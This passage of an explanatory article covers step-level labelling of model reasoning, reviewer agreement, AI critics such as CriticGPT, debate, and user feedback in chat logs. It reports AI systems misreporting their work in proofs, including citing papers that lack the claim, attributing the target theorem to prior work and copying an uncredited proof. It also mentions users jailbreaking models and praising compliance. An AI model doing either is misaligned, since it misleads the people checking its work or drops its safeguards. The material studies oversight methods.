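3. Since n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is divisible by 4 and their product is divisible by 8.
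4. So n³ − n is always divisible by 3 × 8 = 24.
5. When n = 5, n³ − n = 120, so the largest number that always works is 120.

Step 5 is false, because n = 3 gives 24, which is not divisible by 120. The right answer is 24. Step 2 is true, but it leaves out the reason, which is that one of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3.

ProcessBench is a 2024 test set in which human annotators recorded only the earliest error in each solution. According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, its convention counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. A reader can supply the missing reason for step 2 in one sentence, so under this convention the first error is in step 5. LeanPRM can treat the same gap differently. If the formal version of step 2 also states the claim without proving it, Lean rejects it, and the first error moves up to step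 2. Steps 2 through 5 then all count as incorrect, instead of only step 5.

The stricter rule suits proofs, because people read a proof mostly for its reasoning. Hard2Verify's instructions list an "unfounded logical leap" as an error, and its annotators caught some serious ones. In one solution, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal for a single input, then treated them as equal for every input. In another, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. An automated checker that Pandit and colleagues examined accepted both steps.

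But every proof leaves something out, and a rule against all omissions would require writers to spell out trivial facts. Even a strict olympiad grader would probably accept step 2, because the fact is so familiar. The definition in PRM800K's appendix is stricter than it looks. Positive and neutral steps may contain only computations that a labeler can easily verify, and every other step is negative. Read literally, this makes a correct step negative if it is hard to check.

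A formal checker doesn't settle whether a step is sound either. Lean may reject a step because the model made a technical slip in the formal version, even though the English sentence beside it is fine. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used a second model to identify such cases, then had Claude Opus 5 recheck samples of the flagged steps without seeing the labels. Of 30 steps that the second model had labelled unjustified assumptions, Claude judged 13 to be correct and justified. Lean could also accept a formal version of step 2 even though the English sentence gives no reason, because the formal version can use commands that find short proofs automatically.

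The choice of convention affects anything built on the labels. A checker trained on LeanPRM did better than one trained on PRM800K on four of five test sets, but worse on ProcessBench. The difference in how the two training sets label gaps may partly explain this, though they also differ in many other ways.

The most practical test for gaps comes from *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a project that graded whole proofs. Referees had to ask whether a mathematician in the field could fix the problem so reliably that nobody would need to check the fix. If so, the proof needed only minor revisions. The same question works for a single step. Step 2 passes easily, but the equality that Gemini had shown for only one input fails. A separate label for "true but not justified" would let reviewers record both kinds of gap without calling them errors, and a developer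 could later count them under either convention.

### Writing the instructions

Good instructions settle predictable disagreements in advance. The Hard2Verify instructions define a correct step as one that is computationally and logically valid. If the step uses a theorem, the annotator has to confirm that the theorem's conditions hold and that the model states and applies its conclusion correctly. If the model writes that a second case follows "by a similar argument", the annotator has to check that the argument applies to that case.

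The instructions also specify where to record a missing step. If a proof as a whole leaves out a case, the annotator marks its last step as incorrect and explains why. If the omission is in an intermediate result, the annotator marks the step that states the result, along with any later steps that depend on it. For example, if a model splits the real numbers into positive and negative but proves the positive case only for whole numbers, the annotator marks the conclusion of that case. This gives every reviewer the same place to record the gap, but the written explanation is essential because anyone who later sees only the labels would think the concluding sentence was the mistake.

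Instructions should also specify what help reviewers get. Lightman and colleagues gave PRM800K's labelers the correct final answer to help them notice their own misunderstandings, but withheld worked solutions to avoid biasing them towards one method. A labeler who knows that a solution ends in the wrong answer knows it contains an error. This knowledge improves the labels, but it means they are not evidence of how well the same people would review solutions to a problem nobody had solved.

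A proof often has no final answer to check, so Hard2Verify's annotators worked from the official solution and were reminded that it might not be the only valid one. They could also use the internet, mathematical software and language models. Language models are the riskiest of these, because an annotator who relies on one may accept the errors it misses. The best of the 29 automated checkers that Pandit and colleagues tested accepted about a fifth of the incorrect steps, and the weaker ones accepted nearly everything.

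Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, gave graders a more detailed aid, a seven-point marking scheme for each problem. Their collection, ProofBench, contains 435 model-written solutions to 145 competition problems. In the scheme for one problem about the roots of a polynomial, reducing the problem to a simpler case earns one point, and three later stages earn two points each. A flawed proof of the main lemma caps the score at five, and a minor gap loses one point. Graders can therefore deduct points for each omission instead of only marking a proof right or wrong. A model drafted the schemes, and the experts judged about 85% of them to be reasonable and of high quality. Graders could depart from a scheme when a solution took a different valid route, which also gave some protection against flaws in the other 15%.

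Such instructions are rarely right at the first attempt. Pandit and colleagues began with a pilot in which they marked three responses themselves, went through examples with the annotators and revised the wording of the instructions. Ma and colleagues held a calibration phase to agree on how to grade edge cases before full grading began.

### Choosing reviewers and paying for their time

For high-school problems, a project can test applicants instead of asking for degrees. Before the second phase of PRM800K, each labeler marked 30 solutions for which the researchers had already decided which steps a labeler could reasonably call incorrect. The project rejected anyone who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. During the work, it mixed 10 to 20 more of these test problems into each round, removed labelers whose work had become too poor, and wrote teaching material about common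 mistakes. These hidden tests can catch labelers who get tired or drift into their own reading of the rules after passing the first test.

Grading Olympiad proofs requires people who could plausibly have written them. Hard2Verify employed 52 annotators, of whom 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. A response took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and the longest took up to four hours. Each response went through three rounds of review. The paper does not state whether the 63 minutes covers one round or all three, but it seems to cover all three, because 200 responses at 153 minutes each come to 510 hours, which fits the reported total of over 500 hours. If each round took 63 minutes, the total would be 930 hours.

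Hard2Verify took roughly 16 minutes of expert time per step label, with about nine steps per response, compared with about a minute for a whole school problem in the study by Zhou and colleagues. At Hard2Verify's pace, marking as many proofs as LeanPRM contains (10,634) would take about 27,000 hours. The expert time required is the main argument for automatic labels, despite their faults.

### What thirty mathematicians found

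The First Proof project has tested how experts cope with new mathematics. Its organizers collect problems that mathematicians have solved in their research but not yet published, so that no model can look up the answer. The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal experiment with no formal grading. The organizers posted ten problems, gave the public a week to try AI systems on them, then released the solutions and left people to discuss the results online.

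For the second batch, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten new problems themselves and recruited 30 specialists, three for each problem. The systems produced 39 solutions, because one system returned nothing for one problem. The organizers replaced the systems' names with those of animals and gave each solution to two or three referees, who met at Harvard for two days in June and worked much as they would for a journal. The referees judged whole proofs rather than individual steps, and put correctness ahead of originality and style. An editorial board then read their reports and judged five solutions essentially flawless, 12 in need of minor revisions and three in need of major revisions, and rejected the other 19. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system earned one of the two best verdicts.

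Abouzaid and colleagues write that, according to the reports, the solutions tended to treat routine parts in meticulous detail and rush the hardest step, using a phrase such as "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the claim. On a geometry problem, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed to an earlier paper essentially the same theorem it had to prove, then deduced the result from it. Another system invented a definition for its problem's central concept, and a third proved a weaker theorem than the one in the question.

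Some mistakes were much harder to see. In a problem on random processes, one solution cited a genuine result as holding everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning any exceptions are too rare to affect any probability. Those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would struggle to pinpoint this error.

The referees' comments suggest several reasons why the work was hard. Referees had to look up references to find out whether a key step had any support. Solutions to the two most visual problems had no figures. One solution used "admissible" throughout without defining it, and another indicated which of several standard frameworks its calculation relied on only through a passing word near the end. Correct proofs could also be exhausting to check. A referee who rated one solution essentially flawless still found its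 arguments so tangled and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Others complained that some proofs were so pedantic that it was hard to follow the overall argument.

Deciding how serious a gap was could require research. One solution, to a problem about structures called matroids, relied on a claim wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true, spent a long time trying to prove it, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. On another problem, a referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair a solution whose approach was sound.

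Specialists also noticed problems that non-specialists would have missed. Several systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a recent proof by the mathematician Richard Schwartz, in places line by line and with his labels, without crediting him. One of the referees was evidently Schwartz, who had also set the problem. The best-qualified reviewer often has a personal stake in the work, which is another reason to have more than one reviewer.

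### Marking twice and measuring agreement

When two people mark the same steps, the obvious measure is how often they agree. It can mislead when most steps are correct. Suppose that two reviewers each mark 100 steps:

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 80 | 6 |
| First reviewer rejects | 6 | 8 |

They agree on 88 of the 100 steps. But each of them accepts 86 steps, so they would agree on many even if they ignored the content. If each accepted 86% of steps at random, they would both accept 0.86 × 0.86 = 74% and both reject 0.14 × 0.14 = 2%, so they would agree on about 76%.

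Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieved. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here that is (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.50. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The score is modest because the reviewers often disagreed about which steps to reject. The steps that matter to a developer looking for errors are the 20 in the table that at least one reviewer rejected, and the two reviewers agreed on rejecting only 8 of them.

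Kappa depends on the mix of steps as well as on the reviewers. If the two reviewers had both accepted 44 of the 100 steps, both rejected 44, and disagreed on the other 12, with each accepting six, they would still have agreed on 88%, but chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.76. A project should therefore publish the whole table, which has only four numbers.

It should also make clear who agreed with whom, because similar-looking figures can measure different things. PRM800K's 75% threshold is for labelers' agreement with the researchers who wrote the rules, while ProofBench measures how well experts agree with each other. ProofBench's five graders all had experience at the level of a national olympiad or the Putnam, an American university competition. On the 41% of solutions that more than one of them graded, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

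That agreement is encouraging, but less impressive than it sounds. On a scale from 0 to 7, two people who picked scores at random would be within a point of each other about 34% of the time. They would agree more often if most scores were low, and the average for each competition was between 1.3 and 3.1. By the same figure, the graders were at least two points apart on about 22 of some 178 solutions. In the marking scheme for the polynomial problem, a whole stage of the proof is worth two points. Graders who gave the same total may also have found different flaws, because they could each take off two points for different steps.

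The figures for LeanPRM compare two automatic methods, with no people involved. Claude Opus 5 read 99 of its proofs, from before the final filtering. It disputed only one of the 52 that the automatic procedure had labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect. The two methods agreed on 79% of the proofs, with a kappa of 0.57. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues made good use of this result by tracing the disputes mainly to failures in the formal version of a proof and removing those kinds of failure from the collection.

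Pandit and colleagues report three rounds of review but no rate of agreement, so readers cannot tell how often the experts initially disagreed. Reviewing someone else's labels is also a weaker check than marking the solution from scratch, because a reviewer who sees "correct" beside a step may read it less critically.

Reviewers can agree closely and still label steps wrongly. Two reviewers with the same training can miss the same subtle error, as most readers would have missed the one about "almost everywhere". Test items with known errors can reveal these shared blind spots, which don't show up when reviewers are only compared with each other.

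### Settling disagreements

ProofBench's graders resolved their differences by discussion. In First Proof, referees could ask each other clarifying questions about the mathematics but had to reach their own conclusions, and the editors made the final decision. Discussion is better at correcting plain oversights, since a reviewer who missed an error will usually see it once a colleague points it out, but it also favors confident people. An outside decision avoids that but requires another qualified person, and there may be very few in a specialized field.

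Whichever method a project uses, it should save the original labels before reviewers discuss them, because agreement can't be measured from labels changed by discussion. The original labels also show what kind of disagreement it was. If one reviewer found a miscalculation that the other missed, the step is wrong and the disagreement is resolved. If both noticed that step 2 of the divisibility solution gives no reason, but only one called that an error, the instructions are at fault, and settling that one step won't prevent the same disagreement from recurring. Some steps will remain doubtful even after discussion, and the project should record them as doubtful.

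### Steps that depend on evidence

Outside mathematics, a later step can repair an earlier one, so rejecting everything after the first error makes less sense. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, worked with a model that answers factual questions by alternating between reasoning and searching Wikipedia. They had another model, QwQ-32B, label every step as correct or incorrect and explain why, based on both the logic and the evidence the search returned. They kept the labels on steps after an error because the model can recover by running a better search.

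The same would apply in medicine. Suppose that a patient asks a model whether it is safe to take ibuprofen, and the model does the following:

1. It reads the patient's medication list and finds warfarin, a blood thinner.
2. It states that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin.
3. It searches for interactions between the two drugs and finds a warning about bleeding.
4. It advises the patient not to take ibuprofen without speaking to a doctor.

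Step 2 is dangerously wrong. Steps 3 and 4 are good, and a rule that rejected them would penalize the model for checking its own claim. If the reviewer stopped marking at step 2, the labels would not show that the model recovered. A reviewer here should judge each step against the evidence available at that point.

Gaps also need a different rule. If the model here had never opened the medication list and had replied that ibuprofen is safe for most adults, the sentence would be true, but the advice could still cause serious bleeding. Hard2Verify's rule for a missing case works fairly well here. The reviewer marks the final advice as incorrect and writes down which check was missing. But an olympiad problem comes with an official solution that helps a reviewer see which cases a proof must cover, while a doctor reviewing this advice has to decide which checks were essential, and another doctor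 might choose different ones.

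## Using an AI critic to help the reviewer

Marking reasoning takes experts a lot of time, and they still miss flaws. A second model, called a critic, can help by reading the question and the answer and listing suspected flaws. Each comment normally quotes the passage it concerns. The reviewer checks the comments, keeps or rewrites the good ones, deletes the rest, and adds any flaws the critic missed.

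A critic saves the reviewer work when judging a comment is easier than thinking of it. For the tile solution, a critic might object to the conversion in step 4 and point out that the solution ignores grout. The reviewer would keep the first comment and might delete the second if nobody needs the area that precisely. Either decision takes a few seconds.

### How developers train critics

The simplest way to build an AI critic is to train it to imitate human critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to criticize short summaries that answered a question about a passage, then trained a model to write similar critiques. In one example, a model had described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting was a video game. People also judged whether the model's critiques were helpful,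 and the model learned to predict those judgments, so it could list the critiques most likely to be helpful first. A critic trained this way is unlikely to raise an objection that none of the people it learned from would have raised.

A second method uses errors that people insert on purpose. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used it to train CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that criticizes code. Contractors added subtle bugs to model-written programs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs hard to find, they checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The contractors then rated several critiques of each altered program. The researchers trained one model to predict these ratings and used reinforcement learning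 (training by trial and reward) to make CriticGPT write critiques with high predicted ratings.

Inserted bugs make the ratings more reliable, because a rater who knows about the bug can check whether a critique mentions it. Without a known bug, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. But inserted bugs differ from the ones models make. Before the researchers added a search procedure to lengthen its critiques, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

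A third method rewards the critic for the effect of its comments. One model solves a problem, the critic comments, the first model revises its answer, and the critic earns a reward if the revision is right. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that this reward alone produced overcautious critics, which protected right answers but left too many wrong ones uncorrected. When they instead gave 1 point for fixing a wrong answer and 0.2 for keeping a right one, the critics became aggressive, and their comments led the solver to abandon right answers. In both cases the critic got better at judging one kind of answer and worse at judging the other.

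Their solution has two stages. In the first, the critic earns a point whenever its verdict on the original answer is correct. In the second, its reward is

*r*(revised answer) + 0.2 × *r*(verdict) − a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic,

where each *r* is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. On competition mathematics problems, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 45.7% without a critic, 54.1% with the best of the rival critics and 58.4% with this one. The first stage matters less than its prominence in the method suggests. In tests on a smaller model, leaving it out lowered accuracy by one point, from 48.6% to 47.6%, probably because the second stage also rewards correct verdicts.

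This method needs no human critiques, but in these experiments its rewards came from math problems with known answers. The comments are also meant for a model rather than a person. A comment like "Check step 4 again" might be enough to make a model fix the tile solution, but it would give a reviewer very little to verify.

### Early experiments with people

Saunders and colleagues tested their critic on three summaries for each question. A model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberately hidden flaw. One reviewer criticized each summary unaided, and another did so with up to eight comments from the critic. The summaries with hidden flaws give the best evidence, because their writers had recorded what was wrong. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critic and 27% of the time without it.

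The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they did not, although a long list of suggestions could have led reviewers to accept bad ones. Reviewers with help also wrote more critiques, averaging 0.96 valid ones per summary instead of 0.62, but they still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The conditions favored the critic, since reviewers were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, which probably left more for the critic to add.

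The CriticGPT experiments used a harder task. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to review a program. CriticGPT working alone caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted to criticize. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

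McAleese and colleagues also had contractors blindly compare critiques on a second set of bugs, which human reviewers had already caught in ordinary work. The contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided people 62.8% of the time, and preferred critiques people wrote with CriticGPT's help to unaided ones 60.4% of the time. OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reported that people with help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This appears to be the same preference rate, not a 60% increase in bugs found.

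People working with CriticGPT covered the serious problems about as fully as CriticGPT alone, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than unaided people. In one case, CriticGPT examined a function that was supposed to open files only inside a directory called "/safedir". It correctly objected that the code checked only whether the path began with those characters, so a path in "/safedir2" would also pass. A competent reviewer would keep that comment but delete CriticGPT's other complaint, that the function opened files only for reading, because the instructions didn't call for anything else.

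McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. In 24% of the cases where CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. This comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. About three-quarters of its critiques of those answers did not reveal a serious problem.

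### Critics since 2025

To test critics outside code and mathematics, researchers need flawed arguments in which experts have identified the flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five such collections, covering medical exam questions, university-level and largely mathematical problems, graduate-level science, Python programs, and a mix of law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammatical rules.

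For the medical questions, clinicians explained what was wrong with a model's answer without seeing the answer key, spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. For the science questions, specialists started with flawed solutions drafted by a model. They made the errors in most of them subtler, so that a non-expert with internet access might still believe the solution, and then marked the first error. In the mixed set, two or three specialists judged every sentence and agreed moderately (kappas between 0.51 and 0.66). The tests use only the sentences they agreed on, so they leave out the hardest cases.

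Recchia and colleagues then tested five models from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows the two that were generally strongest, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Field | Critic | Flawed solutions rejected | Right flaw named | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | o3-mini | 78% | 66% | 0% |
| Medicine | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 54% | 5% |
| Mathematical problems | o3-mini | 99% | 75% | 23% |
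| Mathematical problems | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 64% | 32% |
| Graduate science | o3-mini | 96% | 62% | 45% |
| Graduate science | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 42% |

On graduate science problems, o3-mini rejected nearly every flawed solution, but it identified the right flaw in fewer than two-thirds of the flawed solutions and rejected almost half of the correct ones. If only 5% of solutions were flawed, as in the earlier example of 1,000 traces, about one in ten of its rejections would be right. A reviewer who trusted it would often look for an error that didn't exist or accept the wrong explanation of a real one.

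These critics did better than some people. A single clinician rejected only 44% of the flawed medical answers, although Recchia and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that an earlier model mostly got wrong. Experts did better at Lojban, classifying 92% of sentences correctly, compared with 84% for the best model. Models and people both struggled with arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the flaw in 24% of these arguments, compared with 26% for experts.

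Long reasoning traces were harder still. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested critics on 1,236 traces, averaging about 4,400 tokens, in which annotators with graduate degrees had marked the faulty sections. The best critic, a version of GPT-4, had an F1 score of 40.8%. F1 combines the share of errors a critic finds with the share of its reports that are right, and is low if either is low. Reasoning models had no advantage as critics, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models.

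Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current critics perform. Claude Opus 5's audit of the LeanPRM labels is more recent, but no person checked its verdicts. All of these tests measured models working alone. The experiments that paired people with critics used models from 2022 and 2024, so it is unclear how much a current critic would add to an expert's review.

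### When the person and the critic miss the same flaws

The number of flaws a reviewer and a critic find together depends on how much their findings overlap, so even accurate measurements of each alone would not predict it. Suppose a set of solutions contains 100 flaws, of which the reviewer finds 60 and the critic finds 70. If their misses are independent, the critic finds 70% of the 40 flaws the reviewer missed, which is 28, and together they find 88. If the critic finds everything the reviewer does, together they find only 70. If the reviewer finds all 30 flaws the critic missed, together they find all 100.

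These totals assume that the reviewer accepts every true comment. If the reviewer wrongly deletes the comments on a quarter of the 28 extra flaws, the total falls from 88 to 81. The reviewer may also search less carefully when a critic is helping.

The critic and the reviewer will probably miss some of the same flaws. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic on critiques from the same group of people it later helped. CriticGPT was trained on ratings from contractors, who are unlikely to reward a critique for finding a flaw they don't recognize. People working with CriticGPT were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone, which resembles the case where the total stays at 70. A critic that shares its training with the model under review may also share that model's mistakes, which could explain DeepSeek-R1's low score on its own traces. Agreement is then weak evidence that a passage is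 sound, as it is with two human reviewers who share blind spots.

### Marking before or after seeing the critic

Neither OpenAI experiment tested whether reviewers should mark the work before they see the critic's comments. In both, the comments were available from the start, and CriticGPT's were already filled in on the form. Contractors often deleted these comments but less often added their own. In the summary experiment, people with help took about as many critiques from the model as unaided people wrote in total. Their total was only about 50% higher, so they wrote roughly half as many critiques themselves as the unaided people did. They may have stopped looking, or the critic may already have covered what they would have written.

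Having the reviewer mark flaws before seeing the critic's list takes longer but keeps a record of what the reviewer found alone. A project can then estimate the total number of flaws with a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. If the reviewer finds 60 flaws and the critic 70, with 42 on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 70 / 42 = 100. This works only if the reviewer and the critic miss flaws independently. If there were 100 flaws but the critic's 70 included all 60 of the reviewer's, the estimate would be 60 × 70 / 60 = 70, which leaves out the 30 that both missed.

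A reasonable compromise is to show reviewers the critic's comments immediately for most work, but have them mark a random sample before seeing the comments. Hidden test items in that sample would also show which flaws both the reviewers and the critic miss.

### Many doubtful comments or a few sure ones

A critic that reports more suspected flaws catches more real ones and invents more. McAleese and colleagues made this adjustable. Their system generated 28 versions of each critique and chose the one with the highest value of

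predicted rating + *w* × number of passages criticized.

A higher *w* favored longer critiques, which averaged from two to five comments across the settings tried. The researchers could not determine which setting would produce the best training data, because that would have required a separate training run for each.

The right number of comments to show depends partly on how long each takes to check. If checking takes two minutes and finding a serious flaw is worth an hour of the reviewer's time, a comment is worth showing when it has more than a one-in-thirty chance of being right. That favors long lists for work like the tile problem, and also for ReasonDiag, which raises many false flags but shows its evidence beside them.

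But this calculation holds only if the reviewer can tell a real flaw from an invented one. Otherwise a false comment can end up in the data as a wrong label, which does far more harm than losing two minutes. In the summary experiment, reviewers sorted good comments from bad about as well as before, but they could easily compare those comments with the passage. For an obscure claim about a software library or a theorem, a few comments with sources would be safer.

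### One critic or two opponents

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model. In the tile floor example, one would argue for 600 square feet and the other for 50. Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018, reasoning that false claims should be harder to defend than to refute, so the debater with the right answer has an advantage.

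According to Recchia and colleagues, judges in experiments from 2023 and 2024 reached the right answer more often after a debate than after hearing a single model argue for a randomly assigned answer. Much of this work used questions about stories the judges had not read, though one study also covered mathematics, coding and logic. The comparison is less favorable to debate than it sounds, because a model that argues for a random answer helps judges much less than a critic that tries to find real flaws.

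Hearing both sides gives the judge an objection to every claim, which should reduce the influence of a single confident critic. However, a weak argument for one side does not mean the other side is right. For each program in FindTheFlaws, an older version of GPT-4 wrote one argument that the program worked and one that it did not. Expert programmers found problems with the argument for the correct side in 323 of 648 cases.

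Recchia and colleagues describe other risks of debate, which may grow as questions get harder. A model that reached an answer by recognizing a pattern may be unable to explain it, so training models to win debates could favor whatever answer is easiest to defend. A dishonest debater could also make an argument so long that its opponent cannot find the error. A critic is better suited to step labels, because it can point out several flaws without framing them as a contest between two answers. Debate may be more useful for a narrow disagreement, such as whether step 2 of the divisibility solution needs a stated reason.

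### Is criticism easier than solving?

The main argument for critics is that finding a mistake is often easier than producing a correct solution, and checking a reported mistake is easier still. In one of Saunders and colleagues' test problems, the model had to choose true or false for each of several variables so that a long list of conditions all held. Finding the right combination can take a lot of searching, but one failed condition proves an attempt wrong, and anyone can check it. Similarly, a reviewer who could not solve the tile problem could still check the error by drawing a 12-by-12 grid and counting the squares.

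Confirming that a solution has no mistakes is harder than finding one, because it requires checking the whole solution. This may be one reason critics wrongly rejected so many correct science solutions. Critics also do better when they know how to solve the problem. When Recchia and colleagues gave a model the correct solution alongside the flawed one, it located the first error in 74% of the science problems and 93% of the math problems, compared with 65% and 75% for the best critics without the correct solution. Models also tend to be poor judges of answers they could not correct themselves.

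McAleese and colleagues found that a critic's comments made no significant difference when contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs correctly solved a difficult programming problem, without running either. The researchers had generated many programs to find pairs that were hard to tell apart but gave the critic only one attempt at each, so a critic with more computing time might have helped.

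A critic may also be unable to explain what is wrong. Saunders and colleagues had their model choose the better of two summaries, using either its own estimate of whether each contained a flaw or people's judgments of how serious its written critiques were. The estimates worked better, and the difference did not shrink in more capable models, but the critiques worked better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. Written critiques also helped where a model that McAleese and colleagues trained to detect altered code failed. In the tenth of cases where that model was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

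Criticism is no easier than solving when a gap depends on knowledge that neither the reviewer nor the critic has. Suppose the patient who asked about ibuprofen also takes a herbal remedy, and neither the doctor nor the critic knows that it increases the risk of bleeding. The critic may remind the doctor to ask about other medicines, but even if the patient names the remedy, both will approve the advice. A second critic with similar training probably would too. Finding the gap would take information from another source, such as a current drug interaction database or a pharmacist.

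## Collecting objections while a system is in use

Once a system is in use, the people who depend on it find flaws that paid reviewers did not look for. A user tells a chatbot that its answer is wrong, a doctor rejects a recommendation, or a customer contests a refusal. These people know their own situation better than a reviewer could, but they seldom see a reasoning trace, and most are trying to get something done rather than improve a model. Their objections are mixed in with thanks and new requests, and some people say nothing when they find a flaw.

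### Five kinds of reaction in conversation

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts the feedback that users give unprompted into five kinds. One of the researchers looked for them in the first 300 conversations of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223. Of these, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all. The replies in this table show how each kind might sound after a model has given the area of the tile floor as 600 square feet.

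| Kind | Possible reply | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "I have 10 by 20 tiles, six inches each. What's the area in square feet?" | 37 |
| Correction | "No, there are 144 square inches in a square foot." | 18 |
| Complaint without correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Request for clarification | "How did you get from inches to feet?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Great, thank you!" | 9 |

Users tell the model what was wrong or how to fix it only in the 18 corrections, so these come closest to a reviewer's critique. When users ask for clarification, they want something they expected to find in the answer, so these requests are closest to a report of a gap. Rephrasing is harder to recognize because the user starts again without mentioning the first answer, and someone has to compare the two requests to see that the first attempt failed.

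People can apply these categories fairly consistently. When a second annotator reread some of the conversations, the two agreed on whether a message contained feedback with a kappa of 0.65, and chose the same kind for 79% of the cases both had found. Software did much worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model search the same conversations. It reported 134 cases, of which 58 were right, and missed 43 of the 101 real ones. They then ran it on about 334,000 conversations, where it labelled 173,859 cases as feedback. If the error rate stayed the same, more than half of those are not feedback, although some of the mistakes are debatable. For example, one user asked how the model worked and then whether it could run on a home computer. The software labelled the second question a request for clarification, and the annotator labelled it a new question.

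### When users object

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Most came from the LMSYS collection, where many users were trying models out, and 34 came from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. More than half of what users wrote in later turns was feedback, nearly all of it negative. The LMSYS figures are inflated because that sample included only conversations in which an earlier study had found feedback. But the WildChat conversations were a random sample, and 30 of their 34 second user messages contained feedback.

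These high rates depend on a broad definition of feedback. Liu and colleagues' example is a user who asks the model to label the y-axis of a plot. The text of the request is the same whether the model left out something any reader would need or the user thought of the label only on seeing the plot.

Liu and colleagues also looked for causes of negative feedback other than a poor answer. Refusals explain little of it, because they made up less than 3% of the models' responses and were about as common before negative feedback as elsewhere. Toxic or badly written requests had at most a small effect. That leaves unsatisfactory answers as the most likely cause, though a model can leave a user unsatisfied without reasoning badly. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked for a yes or a no, got a sentence, and complained about the format, although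 nothing was wrong with the model's reasoning.

Praise was a doubtful sign of a good answer, and a developer who rewarded every praised answer would reward some of the worst ones. In the LMSYS conversations, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Liu and colleagues read them and found many attempts at "jailbreaking", in which a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules and praises it for going along.

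### Objections that apply to one person

A user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The objection is reasonable, but training on it might produce a model that gives everyone vegan pasta. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) use this example in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* to explain why they had a model filter users' objections. The model classified 47.9% of the objections as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human annotator checked 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86% of them.

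A single message can also contain several objections of different scope. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to break each message into separate points and test each one against the original request. A point is a "Fix" if every answer that fully satisfies the request has the property the user is asking for. It is a "Spec", an optional refinement, if only some of those answers have the property. Everything else is "Null", including unrelated requests, contradictions and remarks too vague to act on.

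Suppose the tile user writes, "You divided by 12 instead of 144. Can you show it as a diagram? And what would new tiles cost?" The first point is a Fix, the second a Spec and the third a Null. But the test is only as good as the model's understanding of *V*. For example, an objection about the missing grout lines could be a Fix or a Null depending on what the area is for, and the user didn't say that in the original request.

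### Why training on users' objections gave mixed results

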